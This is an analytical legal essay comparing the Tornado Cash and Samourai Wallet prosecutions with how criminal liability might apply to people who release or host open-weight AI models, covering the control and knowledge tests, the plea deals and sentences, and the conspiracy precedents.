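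Both sides overstate what the email shows. FinCEN never took a position on Samourai, and its employees declined to predict what that position would be. But a prosecutor thought the call important enough to report to supervisors within hours, and warned them about the argument ahead. The defense had good reason to want the email, because the founders claimed to have relied on the same guidance. Rodriguez had said on podcasts in 2021 and 2022 that a wallet developer who never takes custody is not transmitting money.

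At trial, the call would have helped the defense most against prong (B) of Section 1960, failure to register, and much less against the knowledge prong. In June 2025 prosecutors filed a new indictment that left out prong (B), a change L33tz links to the Blanche memo. The defense had asked them in April to drop the whole case under the memo, without success.

### What the founders admitted

Bitcoin Magazine's *Samourai Wallet Developers Plead Guilty* reports that each man said, at back-to-back hearings before Judge Denise Cote, that the two had run Samourai together from 2015 to 2024. Each also admitted that he had learned some of the bitcoin came from crime and had continued to market and operate the service.

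Prosecutors went further in the official announcement, IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service plead guilty* (2025), describing an app designed from the start to move criminal proceeds. Rodriguez's lawyers later wrote that he "did not set out to create a tool" for money laundering, but learned over time what some users were doing and made no attempt to stop them. If running Samourai was money transmitting, that account is enough to satisfy the knowledge prong.

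In exchange for the pleas, prosecutors dropped the money laundering conspiracy charge, which carried up to 20 years, reducing each man's maximum prison sentence from 25 years to five. The men agreed to forfeit $237,832,360.55, the criminal money investigators had traced, but the government accepted $6,367,139.69, the fees Samourai had earned, as full payment. Rodriguez also gave up the right to appeal any sentence of 60 months or less, according to *Samourai Wallet Rodriguez Plead Guilty to 5 Year Imprisonment and $237M Forfeiture* (Lee, 2025). Since 60 months was the legal maximum, the waiver covered any prison term the judge could impose.

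A judge who accepts a guilty plea checks that the defendant understands it and that some facts support it, but nobody argues against the charge. *Crypto Trial of Samourai Wallet Set for Nov 3* (Lee, 2025) reports that the founders had moved to dismiss the indictment in May and that five crypto organizations had asked to argue in their support. By pleading guilty, the founders gave up their best chance of getting an appeals court to decide whether someone who coordinates a mix without holding the keys is transmitting money.

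The pleas are also weak evidence that prosecutors were right about the law. A defendant with a fair chance of acquittal might still plead guilty and face at most five years in prison rather than risk 25 at trial. A week later, Storm's jury deadlocked on money laundering, but Rodriguez and Hill could not have known that when they pleaded. Their messages might also have persuaded a jury to convict them of that charge, even though Storm's messages did not persuade his.

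### The sentences

Rodriguez's lawyers asked for a year and a day in prison. Morris reports in *Keonne Rodriguez Sentenced to 5 Years in Prison, $250,000 Fine* that probation officers recommended 42 months and prosecutors sought the maximum of 60. Judge Cote sentenced him to 60 months on 6 November 2025.

The judge said the maximum sentence was necessary to deter Rodriguez and others. She had a "troubling reaction" to his letter to the court, which presented Samourai as a way to protect financial privacy. "We all want financial privacy," she said, but she did not think that was really at stake, and she found nothing in the letter about the suffering Samourai had made possible. Prosecutors also told her that Rodriguez had kept a six-page escape plan at home involving burner phones and motels that take cash, according to CoinDesk's *Samourai Wallet Developer Sentenced to 5 Years in Prison*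 (2025). When Rodriguez told her that he was truly sorry, she replied that his letter had shown a man with "moral blinders on".

Hill, who was 67, received four years on 19 November. Judge Cote said she would have given him five years as well if not for his age and a recent autism diagnosis, which would make prison harder for him than for most people. His lawyer said Hill had thought the non-custodial design put a "forcefield" around what he did. "There's a way of arguing that no law was violated — that's just not true," the judge answered, as quoted in CoinDesk's *Samourai Wallet Co-Founder Bill Hill Sentenced to 4 Years in Prison* (2025). Hill had already admitted the crime and nobody had asked her to decide what Section 1960 covers, so her answer was not a ruling on that question.

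Each man also received a $250,000 fine and three years of supervised release. Hill may serve his release in Lisbon, where he lives with his wife, but he is barred from working in the cryptocurrency industry during that time (Baydakova, *William Hill Sentenced To Four Years In Prison*).

L33tz points out that the prosecutors' sentencing memo dealt mostly with money laundering and sanctions evasion, although they had dropped the laundering charge and never brought one for sanctions evasion. Federal judges can generally consider such conduct when choosing a sentence within the legal maximum. The plea deal capped the prison terms at five years, but prosecutors could still present the more serious allegations to the judge.

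### Prison and the pardon campaign

Rodriguez was due to enter the federal prison camp at Morgantown, West Virginia, on 19 December 2025, and Hill had to surrender by 2 January 2026. On 15 December, reporters asked President Trump about a pardon for Rodriguez. Trump said, "I've heard about it, I'll look at it," and told Attorney General Pam Bondi to examine the case, according to The Block's *Trump to review pardon for Samourai Wallet co-founder Keonne Rodriguez* (2025). A petition for the two founders had more than 7,200 signatures that month, according to Protos' *The three people who could really get Samourai devs pardoned*.

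Their supporters had some reason to hope for a pardon. In October 2025 Trump had pardoned Changpeng Zhao, founder of the crypto exchange Binance, who had pleaded guilty over the exchange's weak controls on money laundering and received four months in prison. Gizmodo noted that Binance had far more control over its users' funds than Samourai did. Trump had also pardoned Ross Ulbricht, who created the Silk Road drug market. According to the Samourai indictment, more than 1,500 bitcoin from Silk Road went through Samourai's mixer.

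Prosecutors filed the charges during the Biden administration, and Rodriguez blamed the case on a "weaponized Biden DOJ". But Trump's Justice Department negotiated the pleas and asked for the maximum sentences. Trump had promised only to look at the case, and there is no clear sign that he has since pardoned either man or shortened either sentence.

### How the case differs from Storm's

Storm's prosecutors had nothing like Hill's advice on Dread or Rodriguez's public invitation to hackers, so they had to argue mainly from what he knew and what he kept running. Someone who releases an open-weight model and has never courted criminals can easily point to that difference from the Samourai case. The Samourai founders' admission that they learned about criminal use and carried on would be harder to dismiss.

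Storm's lawyers could test the government's evidence in front of a jury, but no jury examined the Samourai messages. Storm can still ask the Second Circuit to decide whether Section 1960 covers software like his, whereas Rodriguez and Hill have already conceded that it covered theirs.

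## Three views on whether developers answer for misuse

The Manhattan prosecutors believe that a developer who knows criminals rely on a service, profits from it and keeps it going has taken part in their crimes. Storm's supporters answer that making a general-purpose tool is different from joining its users' crimes, and that the prosecutors' rule would put every software author at risk. Others accept that software with both harmful and harmless uses may call for legal duties, but want legislatures, regulators and civil courts to set those duties before prosecutors charge anyone.

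Few writers have explicitly applied the mixer cases to AI, and those few were not writing about published weights. Storm wrote about ChatGPT and Gemini, which run on their developers' servers. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, apply the Storm and Pertsev cases to autonomous AI agents and ask who counts as the operator. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, draws on a Justice Department speech about crypto to predict how prosecutors will treat AI developers. Each view's implications for open-weight models are therefore mostly inferred.

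### Keeping a service going for criminals

After Storm's conviction, Jay Clayton, then the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, said new technology "cannot be an excuse for criminality". The announcement from his office, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, relies on the founders' running of the service, their profits and Storm's knowledge of specific thefts. It adds that the criminal money benefited the business. That is plausible for a mixer, because each extra deposit makes every other user's money harder to trace.

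On this view, Storm is like someone who keeps renting vans to a burglar after the victims have called him. The van owner may not want the burglaries, but he takes the money knowing what the next rental is for.

Prosecutors accept that the argument depends on what a developer does after writing the code. At the hearing in April 2026, Judge Failla asked prosecutor Ben Arad whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. When she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that could be a crime. "You were better off before you started talking," she replied, according to Crypto Valley Journal, though she warned both sides not to read too much into her questions.

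Arad's first answer would help someone who only publishes a model. Someone who kept publishing improved versions after learning that a criminal group depended on the model would be in a situation closer to Storm's.

The prosecutors' position is harder to extend to AI where it relies on the claim that Tornado Cash had little lawful use. Index.vn's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's argument to dismiss the case* reports that they told Judge Failla there was no evidence it was capable of "substantial or commercially significant" noncriminal uses. That is hard to reconcile with their own expert's testimony, which traced only about half the money to big hacks and scams. The Dutch judge who convicted Pertsev went further and called Tornado Cash "by its nature and design, a tool intended for criminals". That description could not plausibly fit a general-purpose language model, but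 it could fit a version that somebody has fine-tuned for writing malware and sells to criminals.

Other law enforcement groups share the prosecutors' view of mixers. The National Sheriffs' Association (2026) wrote to the Senate Banking Committee to oppose a "blanket exemption" for mixers, arguing that they make it harder to trace stolen assets and return them to victims. It conceded that some software developers are not transmitting money. It also quoted a warning from the association of federal prosecutors that the exemption then before the Senate "risks shielding conduct that current law properly treats as money transmission".

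In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a subscription app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. It is a rare case of a court convicting AI developers over what a chatbot wrote. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the court treated the way the two had changed the model's instructions and configured its safety limits as evidence that they wanted explicit conversations. The case has no authority in the United States, but its reasoning is close to the Manhattan prosecutors' because the court focused on the service the defendants ran rather than on what the underlying model could do.

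The Just Security guide has a more useful comparison for rogue agents, where no human criminal stands between the developer and the harm. Marjorie Knoller of California kept two large dogs that had been involved in about 30 incidents of aggression or loss of control. Neighbors and professionals repeatedly warned her, but she kept walking the dogs unmuzzled, and they killed a neighbor. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The guide suggests that an AI developer might face charges after ignoring repeated, credible warnings of specific and serious harm and rejecting feasible safeguards, although it rates the present risk as low. The comparison fits a company that hosts its model better than one that releases it, because Knoller could have muzzled the dogs on any day before the attack, while a releaser's last chance to act on a warning may come before publication.

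### The golem

*Regulating DAOs*, a 2022 Schneier on Security essay by security expert Bruce Schneier and political scientist Henry Farrell, makes a broader argument about people who set autonomous code running, comparing Tornado Cash to the golem, a clay figure in Jewish legend. In most versions, the golem comes to life when someone writes the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead, begins to do terrible things, and stops only when a rabbi erases a letter, leaving the word for "death". Schneier and Farrell say that Tornado Cash's creators wrote in "indelible ink", because they set the program never to accept an update.

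Their main worry is that if courts decided nobody could regulate such programs, anyone planning an illegal business would have reason to turn it into self-running code "and then throw away the key". They expect the problem to grow with robots, which could also be built to follow their first instructions and reject all later ones.

The essay defends the Treasury's wish to act against Tornado Cash. It does not call for prison sentences, and it rejects a ban on this kind of software. So the analogy supports a duty on people who start something they cannot stop, but leaves open whether a regulator or a prosecutor should enforce it. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a crypto policy group, wrote a rebuttal.

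The golem legend fits open weights only in part, because weights do nothing until someone builds an agent around them. The person who releases them is more like a potter who hands out clay figures and leaves other people to write the word that brings them to life. A person who starts an agent with its own money and no off switch is closer to the golem's maker. Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents".

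### Making a tool that other people misuse

The DeFi Education Fund (2024) gives the fullest statement of the opposing view in its brief supporting Storm's motion to dismiss the case. The Fund takes no position on whether Storm was guilty. It argues that the indictment's theory would impose "boundless liability" on developers for what strangers do with their inventions, and points out that carmakers are not generally liable for drivers who use cars as weapons.

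The carmaker is an easy case because it does not run a service that the driver depends on. The brief's software examples are stronger. In one, an email provider learns that a sanctioned group has used its accounts to buy and sell goods, but keeps paying for its servers. In another, an app developer learns that someone in a sanctioned country has downloaded the app, but keeps fixing bugs. The brief argues that both would be criminals under the government's reading of sanctions law, because they continued after they knew.

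The email example is the hardest for prosecutors, because a provider that charges for accounts also knows of criminal use, profits from the service and keeps it running. Prosecutors could answer that most email is innocent while much of Tornado Cash's money was stolen. That difference is real, but the knowledge prong as written sets no minimum share of criminal money, so a developer cannot tell from the statute what share would create liability.

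The brief also reviews the 78 most recent criminal prosecutions of individuals under the sanctions statute. In every one, the government alleged that the defendant had dealt directly with a sanctioned party or taken some step knowing that it would reach one. The brief identifies only two recent conspiracy cases against software developers, and both defendants had marketed their programs to Iranian companies. This shows that the charge against Storm was new, but not that it was wrong, since a new kind of service will eventually produce a first case.

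The fund argues that the indictment did not accuse the founders of doing anything differently after North Korean hackers arrived in April 2022. It compares the founders to a safe maker who builds a safe around a customer's valuables and never learns the combination. The comparison describes custody fairly but leaves out the purpose of the pools, which is to hide whose money is whose. In its brief, the fund also concedes that whoever runs a website can screen its visitors.

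It quotes Judge Failla's own words back to her, though she still sent Storm's case to trial. In a 2023 civil suit over a decentralized exchange, she had imagined bank robbers escaping in a self-driving car and written that "one would not sue the car company for facilitating the wrongdoing".

Two weeks after the Samourai arrests, Senators Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, made a narrower argument in a letter to the attorney general, *Money Transmitting Business Registration and Non-Custodial Crypto Asset Software* (2024). They noted that the federal registration statute defines money transmission as "accepting" funds and then transmitting them, and argued that a developer who never controls the funds has not accepted them. Without that limit, they argued, the law could cover internet providers and postal carriers, which also carry messages about payments. They added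 that FinCEN had taken the same position for a decade, and that people cannot know their obligations when two federal agencies disagree.

The senators' reading of the word "accepting" doesn't help someone who releases an AI model, because publishing weights isn't money transmission by any definition. The comparison with carriers could help, since it rests on the idea that providing something everyone uses doesn't make the provider a party to each use.

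Storm's lawyers focused on mental state in the acquittal motion, calling the government's case a "negligence theory", as DL News' *Prosecutors continue to pursue Roman Storm despite DOJ guidance* reports. Prosecutors replied that the judge had already rejected that description and that the founders had controlled most aspects of Tornado Cash. Some of Storm's supporters overstate the verdict. The count on which the jury convicted him required at least knowledge, but Blockworks' *Tornado Cash developer conviction raises alarm for open-source devs*, an opinion piece, warned that publishing code could now bring liability "regardless of intent or control".

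Storm extended the argument to AI on 14 August 2026. Crowdfund Insider's *Tornado Cash Co-Founder Roman Storm Challenges Google and OpenAI Over DOJ Logic* (2026) describes a post in which he cited reporting that North Korean IT workers, whose salaries help pay for weapons programs, use ChatGPT for writing and coding and prefer Gemini for forging documents. Storm said both companies have long known this and still collect subscriptions. He called jailing their founders absurd and said the case against him was absurd for the same reason.

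The parallel is imperfect because OpenAI and Google can close a forger's account, whereas nobody could expel a thief from the pools. Storm's argument applies better to someone who only publishes weights than to either company or to Storm, because that person earns nothing from a free download and has no service to maintain.

The Just Security guide gives this some indirect support. It separates creators, who build a model, from operators, who also host it and can watch how people use it. It discusses liability for other people's crimes in connection with operators and companies that build a model into their own services. A person who publishes weights and hosts nothing would be only a creator, and would mainly risk liability for the kind of recklessness Knoller was convicted of.

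### Setting the rules first

Someone can think Storm behaved badly and still object to using a criminal trial to decide what developers owe the public. Money Laundering News' *Tornado Cash Jury Deadlocked on Most Serious Charges* (2025) describes authorities "trying to fit a square peg in a round hole" and says the result leaves developers unsure what they must do about their users.

In legal terms, this is a complaint about fair notice. Constitutional due process requires a criminal law to warn people what it forbids, and under the rule of lenity courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favor. Storm argued that every count failed the fair-notice test because of FinCEN's guidance, according to DLA Piper (2024). Judge Failla rejected the argument in September 2024. Coin Center complained in *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* that she gave her reasons on a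 conference call and did not intend to publish a full written ruling. A developer who wanted to follow her reasoning therefore had to find the transcript.

The complaint is strong against a charge of failing to register, because the regulator's own guidance indicated that registration wasn't required. It is much weaker against a charge of knowingly moving stolen money, because most people would realize without reading a regulation that this might be a crime.

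The DeFi Education Fund (2025) has made the same point in another case, against two brothers whom prosecutors accuse of exploiting Ethereum to take about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds. Inner City Press (2026) reports that the fund's proposed brief, filed after a mistrial, argues that due process requires the government to make new rules for novel technologies through lawmaking. The fund mostly wants those rules to protect developers, as do Senators Lummis and Wyden. *Lummis, Wyden Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Blockchain Developers*, from Senator Lummis's office, describes their later bill, which would shield people who only publish or maintain blockchain software from money transmitter requirements.

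In AI, people who want rules first more often ask for new duties. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and that each developer alone decides whether to release a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model openly, and proposes tiers of openness based on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. The dri.es blog post *Responsibility follows control* would give each party rules for the decisions it controls, much as the law sets separate rules for carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve them. The post's approach would block a release only rarely.

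Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has published proposals for regulating open-weight ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* finds the company's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favor large AI companies. It argues that regulators should consider capability and risk, not just openness.

Whether civil courts should hold developers responsible for misuse is disputed. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that ordinary tort law, the law of suits for damages, should apply to open models. In Choi's view, the assumption that giving software away brings immunity draws on a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from being sued. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that the first real standards would then come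 from "judges and juries with no particular expertise on the topic". Lawsuits are also unfair in the same way as prosecutions, because the court decides what the developer should have done only after the harm. But the unfairness is smaller in a lawsuit, because the loser pays money and does not go to prison.

In 2023 the European Union was considering language that would make whoever released a model liable for foreseeable harm. Some analysts objected that developers could not realistically monitor or prevent misuse after release. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) argues that this excuse stopped being reasonable once it was clear how easily people could retrain large models for dangerous purposes. The paper adds that even without an exemption, the law would probably have blamed whoever made the dangerous version, and that person might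 be unknown. If developers cannot control misuse after release, that may be a reason to excuse them or to demand more care before release.

### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to five questions:

- **Control.** Must a developer be able to stop a use, or hold what passes through the tool, before the law can hold the developer responsible?
- **Knowledge.** When does carrying on after learning of misuse become participation, and how specific must the knowledge be?
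- **Speech.** Prosecutors say Storm's case concerns "the functional use of computer code", while Storm and Coin Center argue that the First Amendment protects its publication.
- **Available crimes.** Which statute could a prosecutor use against a releaser, and would it apply if no person had committed the underlying crime?
- **Prosecutors' choices.** A Justice Department official said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", yet the department is still pursuing Storm.

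## Whether liability requires control over the tool

Since 2020 nobody, including Storm, has been able to stop a withdrawal from a Tornado Cash pool or take out another user's money. Storm's lawyers argued that Section 1960 therefore did not cover the founders, because they could not move users' money and so were not in the business of moving it. Prosecutors replied that the statute does not mention control. Judge Failla agreed with the prosecutors in 2024, and the Second Circuit has not yet considered the question.

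### What FinCEN told the industry

The case for a control requirement relies heavily on the position of FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, which Norris and colleagues trace through three documents. In March 2013, FinCEN described a money transmitter as someone who accepts virtual currency and transmits it. In January 2014, it wrote that producing and distributing software "in and of itself, does not constitute acceptance and transmission of value". In May 2019, it applied the same idea to privacy tools, saying that people who create anonymizing software supply "tools" and are not engaged in money transmission.

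The 2019 guidance was stricter for people who operate services than for people who publish software. Under it, custodial mixers were money transmitters, and the operators of a decentralized application could be too if the application accepted and transmitted value. A developer could reasonably read the guidance as permission to publish a mixer, but it is less clear that it also permitted running the website through which most people used one.

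In November 2025 prosecutors told Judge Failla that the guidance had never made "custody of users' funds" a condition. They knew by then that FinCEN employees had read it differently in the 2023 call about Samourai.

### Transferring what one does not hold

Norris and colleagues argue that a person must possess or control a thing to accept, transmit or transfer it, and that making a tool that other people use to move it is none of these acts. If Ann rents a van and drives a box of cash to Boston, she has transferred the money, but the rental company has not. The Blockchain Association (2024), an industry group, argued in a brief in Storm's case that the statute, the regulations and the guidance all require control. According to DLA Piper, Storm also argued that users kept "total independent control" of their funds and that Tornado Cash charged no fee for transmitting them.

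Prosecutors relied on the statute's phrase "by any and all means". Protos' *Judge rules crypto protocols can be money transmitters without control* reports their argument that Congress could have added a control requirement but did not. They also argued that a USB cable transfers data and a frying pan transfers heat, though neither controls what it transfers.

The examples support only part of the government's argument. People say that a pan transfers heat, but nobody says that the company that made it does. To convict the founders, prosecutors had to show that the founders themselves were in the business of transferring money, not just that their software transferred it.

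The two sides were also relying partly on different laws. Coin Center counts roughly four definitions of money transmission, in the criminal code, the Bank Secrecy Act (the statute behind the registration rules), FinCEN's regulations and its guidance. The registration prong of Section 1960 depends on the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations, which refer to accepting funds, while the knowledge prong uses the criminal code's definition, which does not. FinCEN's guidance is therefore much better evidence on whether Storm had to register than on whether the law let him knowingly move stolen money. Coin Center thought the judge should have dismissed the registration theory, but it conceded that the knowledge theory "may still stand".

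Prosecutors dropped the registration theory before trial, but the dispute over control remained. They acknowledged in the Samourai case that even under the knowledge prong they had to prove "money transmitting" as Section 1960 defines it. Norris and colleagues are right that a developer who never transferred anything cannot violate any of the three prongs. But they go too far in concluding from this concession that the government must prove everything the registration prong requires, because the knowledge prong does not depend on a duty to register.

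### Judge Failla's ruling

Judge Failla denied Storm's motion to dismiss on 26 September 2024, according to Gibson Dunn's *Digital Assets Recent Updates* (2024). She let both the registration and the knowledge theories go forward. She said "control is not a necessary requirement" of the offense. Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement* (2024) summarizes her reading as requiring only that the defendant played some role in facilitating and transferring funds. Protos reports that she treated control as one of four tests that courts use. She did not think Tornado Cash was "meaningfully different" from other money-transmitting firms, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm to face trial*.

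According to Norris and colleagues, she relied on several features together. The founders had created the software and an optional website interface. They paid for and controlled the website. They also promoted Tornado Cash and perhaps sometimes received payments when people used it.

The court relied heavily on the website. Crowell & Moring's *Tornado Cash Charges Set Stage for Clash Over Control* explains that people could use the pools without it, though this was considerably harder. In effect, the court accepted control over the easiest route to the money in place of control over the money itself.

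Judge Failla was deciding only whether the indictment described a crime, so she had to assume that its allegations were true. She also did not have to say which of the features was essential. A developer who runs a website but charges nothing, or who charges a fee but runs no website, cannot tell from her ruling whether that is enough for liability. After the ruling, Steptoe still called it unsettled whether the developer of a non-custodial protocol "transmits" funds under the knowledge prong.

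Fenwick's phrase "some role", read literally, also covers many people. Infura, the website's cloud provider, played some role, and Chainalysis played a more direct one when it ran a relayer. If facilitating is enough for liability, companies like these differ from the founders mainly in what each knew about the money.

### Why the Fifth Circuit's ruling did not end the case

Two months later, the Fifth Circuit gave much more weight to the lack of control over the pools, though on a different question. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* concerned whether the Treasury could sanction the immutable contracts. The sanctions statute allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, and the court held that property must be something a person can own.

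An owner can normally exclude other people from using their property. After a 2020 procedure involving more than a thousand volunteers permanently removed anyone's ability to change the pools, nobody could exclude anyone from using them. The sanctions prohibited Americans from using the pools but could not prevent anyone, including North Korean hackers, from withdrawing from them.

The Treasury also argued that its own regulations define property to include contracts and services. The court answered that a contract needs an agreement between at least two parties, and that a smart contract of this kind has only code on one side. The judges regarded the code as a tool that people use in performing a service, not as a service itself.

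Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) notes that the Justice Department kept prosecuting Storm despite the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Van Loon*. The department had a good legal reason to continue, because that decision was about who owns the pools and Storm's jury had to decide what the founders did around them. A Manhattan judge who fully agreed with *Van Loon* could still have sent the case to trial, since the founders owned and ran the website whether or not anybody owned the pools.

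The court's distinction between a tool and a service also helps the prosecution. If the pools were only a tool, prosecutors can say that the founders supplied the service. After the verdict, Clayton said that Storm and Tornado Cash "provided a service for North Korean hackers", according to his office's announcement, *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*. Crypto Valley Journal reports that Pertsev's lawyer has looked at whether the decision could help in the Dutch appeal. The decision may be more useful there because the Dutch judge relied on the nature of the tool itself.

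Someone who releases an AI model would have trouble relying on the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. Releasers usually attach a license, which assumes they have rights in the weights, and anyone who holds a copy can keep other people from using that copy.

### Two bills on control

Congress could settle the matter for cryptocurrency by writing a control test into the law. The CLARITY Act, a broad bill to regulate digital assets, would keep developers who do not control users' funds from being treated as money transmitters. The House passed it 294 to 134 in July 2025. In February 2026, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill that would put the test into Section 1960 itself.

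The effect of a control test would depend on which statute Congress put it in. Changing only the Bank Secrecy Act's definition would remove the duty to register but could leave Section 1960's knowledge prong as it is, because that prong has its own definition. Amending Section 1960 would cover both. Unless Congress made it retroactive, even that amendment would not automatically cancel liability for what Storm did before it passed.

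Neither bill has become law. On 15 September 2026, a Senate motion to take up the CLARITY Act failed 49 to 50, with all Democrats and four Republicans opposed; it needed 60 votes (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The vote was procedural and left the bill pending (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026), but all pending bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Daodu (*Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026) thinks the bill is unlikely to pass by then and expects the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, to write their own version. There is no sign that the February bill has passed either chamber.

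The Senate defeat is weak evidence of senators' views on developers. Since the vote, Senator Lummis and the Democrats have argued mainly about tokens that resemble company shares and how exchanges should hold customers' money. A future bill could drop the disputed parts and keep the control test, or do the reverse.

### Weights, download pages and paid hosting

Storm's argument about control would be stronger if made by someone who only publishes AI weights. Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into components that a company can open or keep closed separately. These include the weights, operational control and records (who runs the system and keeps its logs), and the application layer (the product people use). A company can publish its weights and keep the rest, much as Tornado Cash's founders gave up control of the pools but kept the website.

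| Part of Tornado Cash | Closest part of a model release | Who can still change or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Pool contracts | Weights that others have downloaded | Whoever holds each copy |
| Website | Download page, or a hosted version of the model | The releaser, or the site that hosts the page |
| Changes to the website and relayer system | New model versions, fixes to companion software | The releaser |
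| Relayers | Cloud companies that run the model for a fee | Those companies |
| Relayer fees and TORN | Subscriptions, license fees | Whoever sets the price |

The two tools compared in the first row are less alike than they look. A pool contract carries out a transfer each time somebody calls it, whereas downloaded weights do nothing by themselves. Tornado Cash users also depended on one another for their anonymity, while a person running a downloaded model needs no other users and nothing further from the releaser. Prosecutors have conceded that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime, so it would be hard for them to argue that a person who posts weights and has no further involvement is operating something.

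A download page resembles the Tornado Cash website in that the releaser can take it down. But most Tornado Cash users used the website for each deposit and withdrawal, while a person needs the download page only once. Closing the page does not affect an agent that is already running, and other people may have posted copies elsewhere. Leaving it up after a disaster gives new users the model and might show indifference, but it is weak evidence that the releaser is operating a service for existing users.

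Whether releasing new versions amounts to control is a closer question. Prosecutors said in an April 2026 filing that Storm had deployed, maintained and updated Tornado Cash while collecting millions in fees. Publishing an improved model sounds similar, but old copies stay the same unless their holders choose to replace them. The releaser has more control if they also maintain a program that turns the model into an agent, and each copy of that program checks their server daily for updates and new tools. They can then change what those agents do, or perhaps stop them, and a prosecutor could fairly call that running a service.

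Paid hosting of an AI model has nearly every feature that Judge Failla relied on. The company made the software, pays for and controls the interface through which people use it, advertises it and collects money from users. It has more control than Storm had because the model runs on its own machines, so it cannot claim that it lacked control over the model. A custodial mixer like Bitcoin Fog is therefore a better comparison.

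A company's control over the model it hosts does not extend to copies running elsewhere. Tornado Cash's website and pools worked on the same transactions, which let prosecutors present them as one service. By contrast, a company's business of hosting its model for paying customers has no part in what a stranger's downloaded copy does if it goes rogue. A prosecutor would need some other link between the company and that copy, such as the update server in the example above.

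The companies that run open-weight models for customers are the closest equivalent to Tornado Cash's relayers. A releaser who gets nothing from these companies has little to do with their business. One who takes a share of their revenue, helps them set up the model and decides which of them may use it is more like a founder who designed the relayer network and held TORN. A court would probably give more weight to those arrangements together than to any single payment, as Judge Failla seems to have done with the website. She also counted promotion against Storm, but almost every releaser announces a new model, and an announcement alone doesn't give the releaser control over how people use it.

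### No licensing crime for AI models

For count two in Storm's case, prosecutors mainly had to show that the founders ran a money transmitting business, along with an agreement and knowledge about the funds. Showing that someone hosted a model or shipped an update would help a prosecutor much less, because no federal crime like Section 1960 covers publishing or running an AI model without a license. Even if a releaser counted as the operator of a service, the prosecutor would still have to find a crime that the releaser committed or helped somebody else commit.

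Another judge could apply the same reasoning to a statute about computers and find that a person who keeps running the usual means of using a piece of code is carrying on an activity through it, even if nobody can change the code. The judge would not have to do so, and "transferring funds by any and all means" is unusually broad language for a criminal law. A statute with a narrower verb would leave less room for this reasoning. Likewise, a control test that Congress wrote for money transmitters would not protect anyone who releases a model.

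This could change if Congress created an AI license with post-release duties that open models could not meet, like those in the vetoed California bill. If such a law carried criminal penalties, a releaser could break it on the day of publication, before anyone misused the model.

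## When knowledge of misuse becomes participation in a crime

With no licensing crime to charge, a prosecutor would probably accuse someone who releases a model of joining another person's crime. In cases against suppliers, American courts generally don't treat a seller as a criminal just for knowing that some customers are criminals. They do uphold convictions when the seller also tries to make the crime succeed, and most of the disagreement is about what counts as trying.

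### Sugar and morphine

In the late 1930s, federal prosecutors in upstate New York charged 68 people with conspiring to run illegal stills. Some defendants distilled the liquor, and others, including Salvatore and Joseph Falcone, sold the distillers sugar and yeast, according to the appeals court opinion in vLex's *United States v. Falcone*. A jury convicted members of both groups, but the appeals court reversed the suppliers' convictions. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in *United States v. Falcone* (Justice Stone, 1940), holding that someone who sells materials knowing they will go into illegal liquor, but not knowing of a conspiracy to make it, has not joined the conspiracy.

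Judge Learned Hand had reasoned more broadly in the appeals court that a merchant who sells on the open market becomes liable only by taking steps to "promote" the buyer's crime and "make it his own". Justice Elena Kagan quoted that reasoning 85 years later in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Hand's court, the Second Circuit, would hear any appeal in Storm's case.

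Three years after *Falcone*, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company that sold morphine to a small-town doctor, John Tate, who distributed it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Direct Sales sold Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. It carried on after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

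Justice Rutledge distinguished *Falcone* because jurors could infer that Direct Sales both knew what Tate was doing and intended to cooperate with him. The Court also relied on the difference between the goods. Anyone could buy sugar, but the law tightly restricted morphine, so a seller could infer much more about the buyer from an enormous order for morphine.

Both cases were criminal prosecutions for conspiracy, as Storm's was. *Direct Sales* is the better case for the government because the company ignored an official warning. But the company also dealt with a specific customer, Tate, whose orders made little sense unless he was breaking the law, and it encouraged him to buy more. Someone who posts model weights for free download has no sales records that would reveal a customer like him.

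### Three lawsuits against suppliers

The Supreme Court has decided three more cases against suppliers since 2023, and the suppliers won each time. All three were civil, so the plaintiffs sought money or court orders and nobody risked prison.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack sued several social media companies, alleging that the companies knew ISIS supporters recruited and raised money on their platforms and did too little to remove them. The Court ordered the suit dismissed. As Kagan later summarized the decision, the companies had treated ISIS like their more than a billion other users, and "at most allegedly stood back and watched". They had given the group no special treatment, encouragement or advice.

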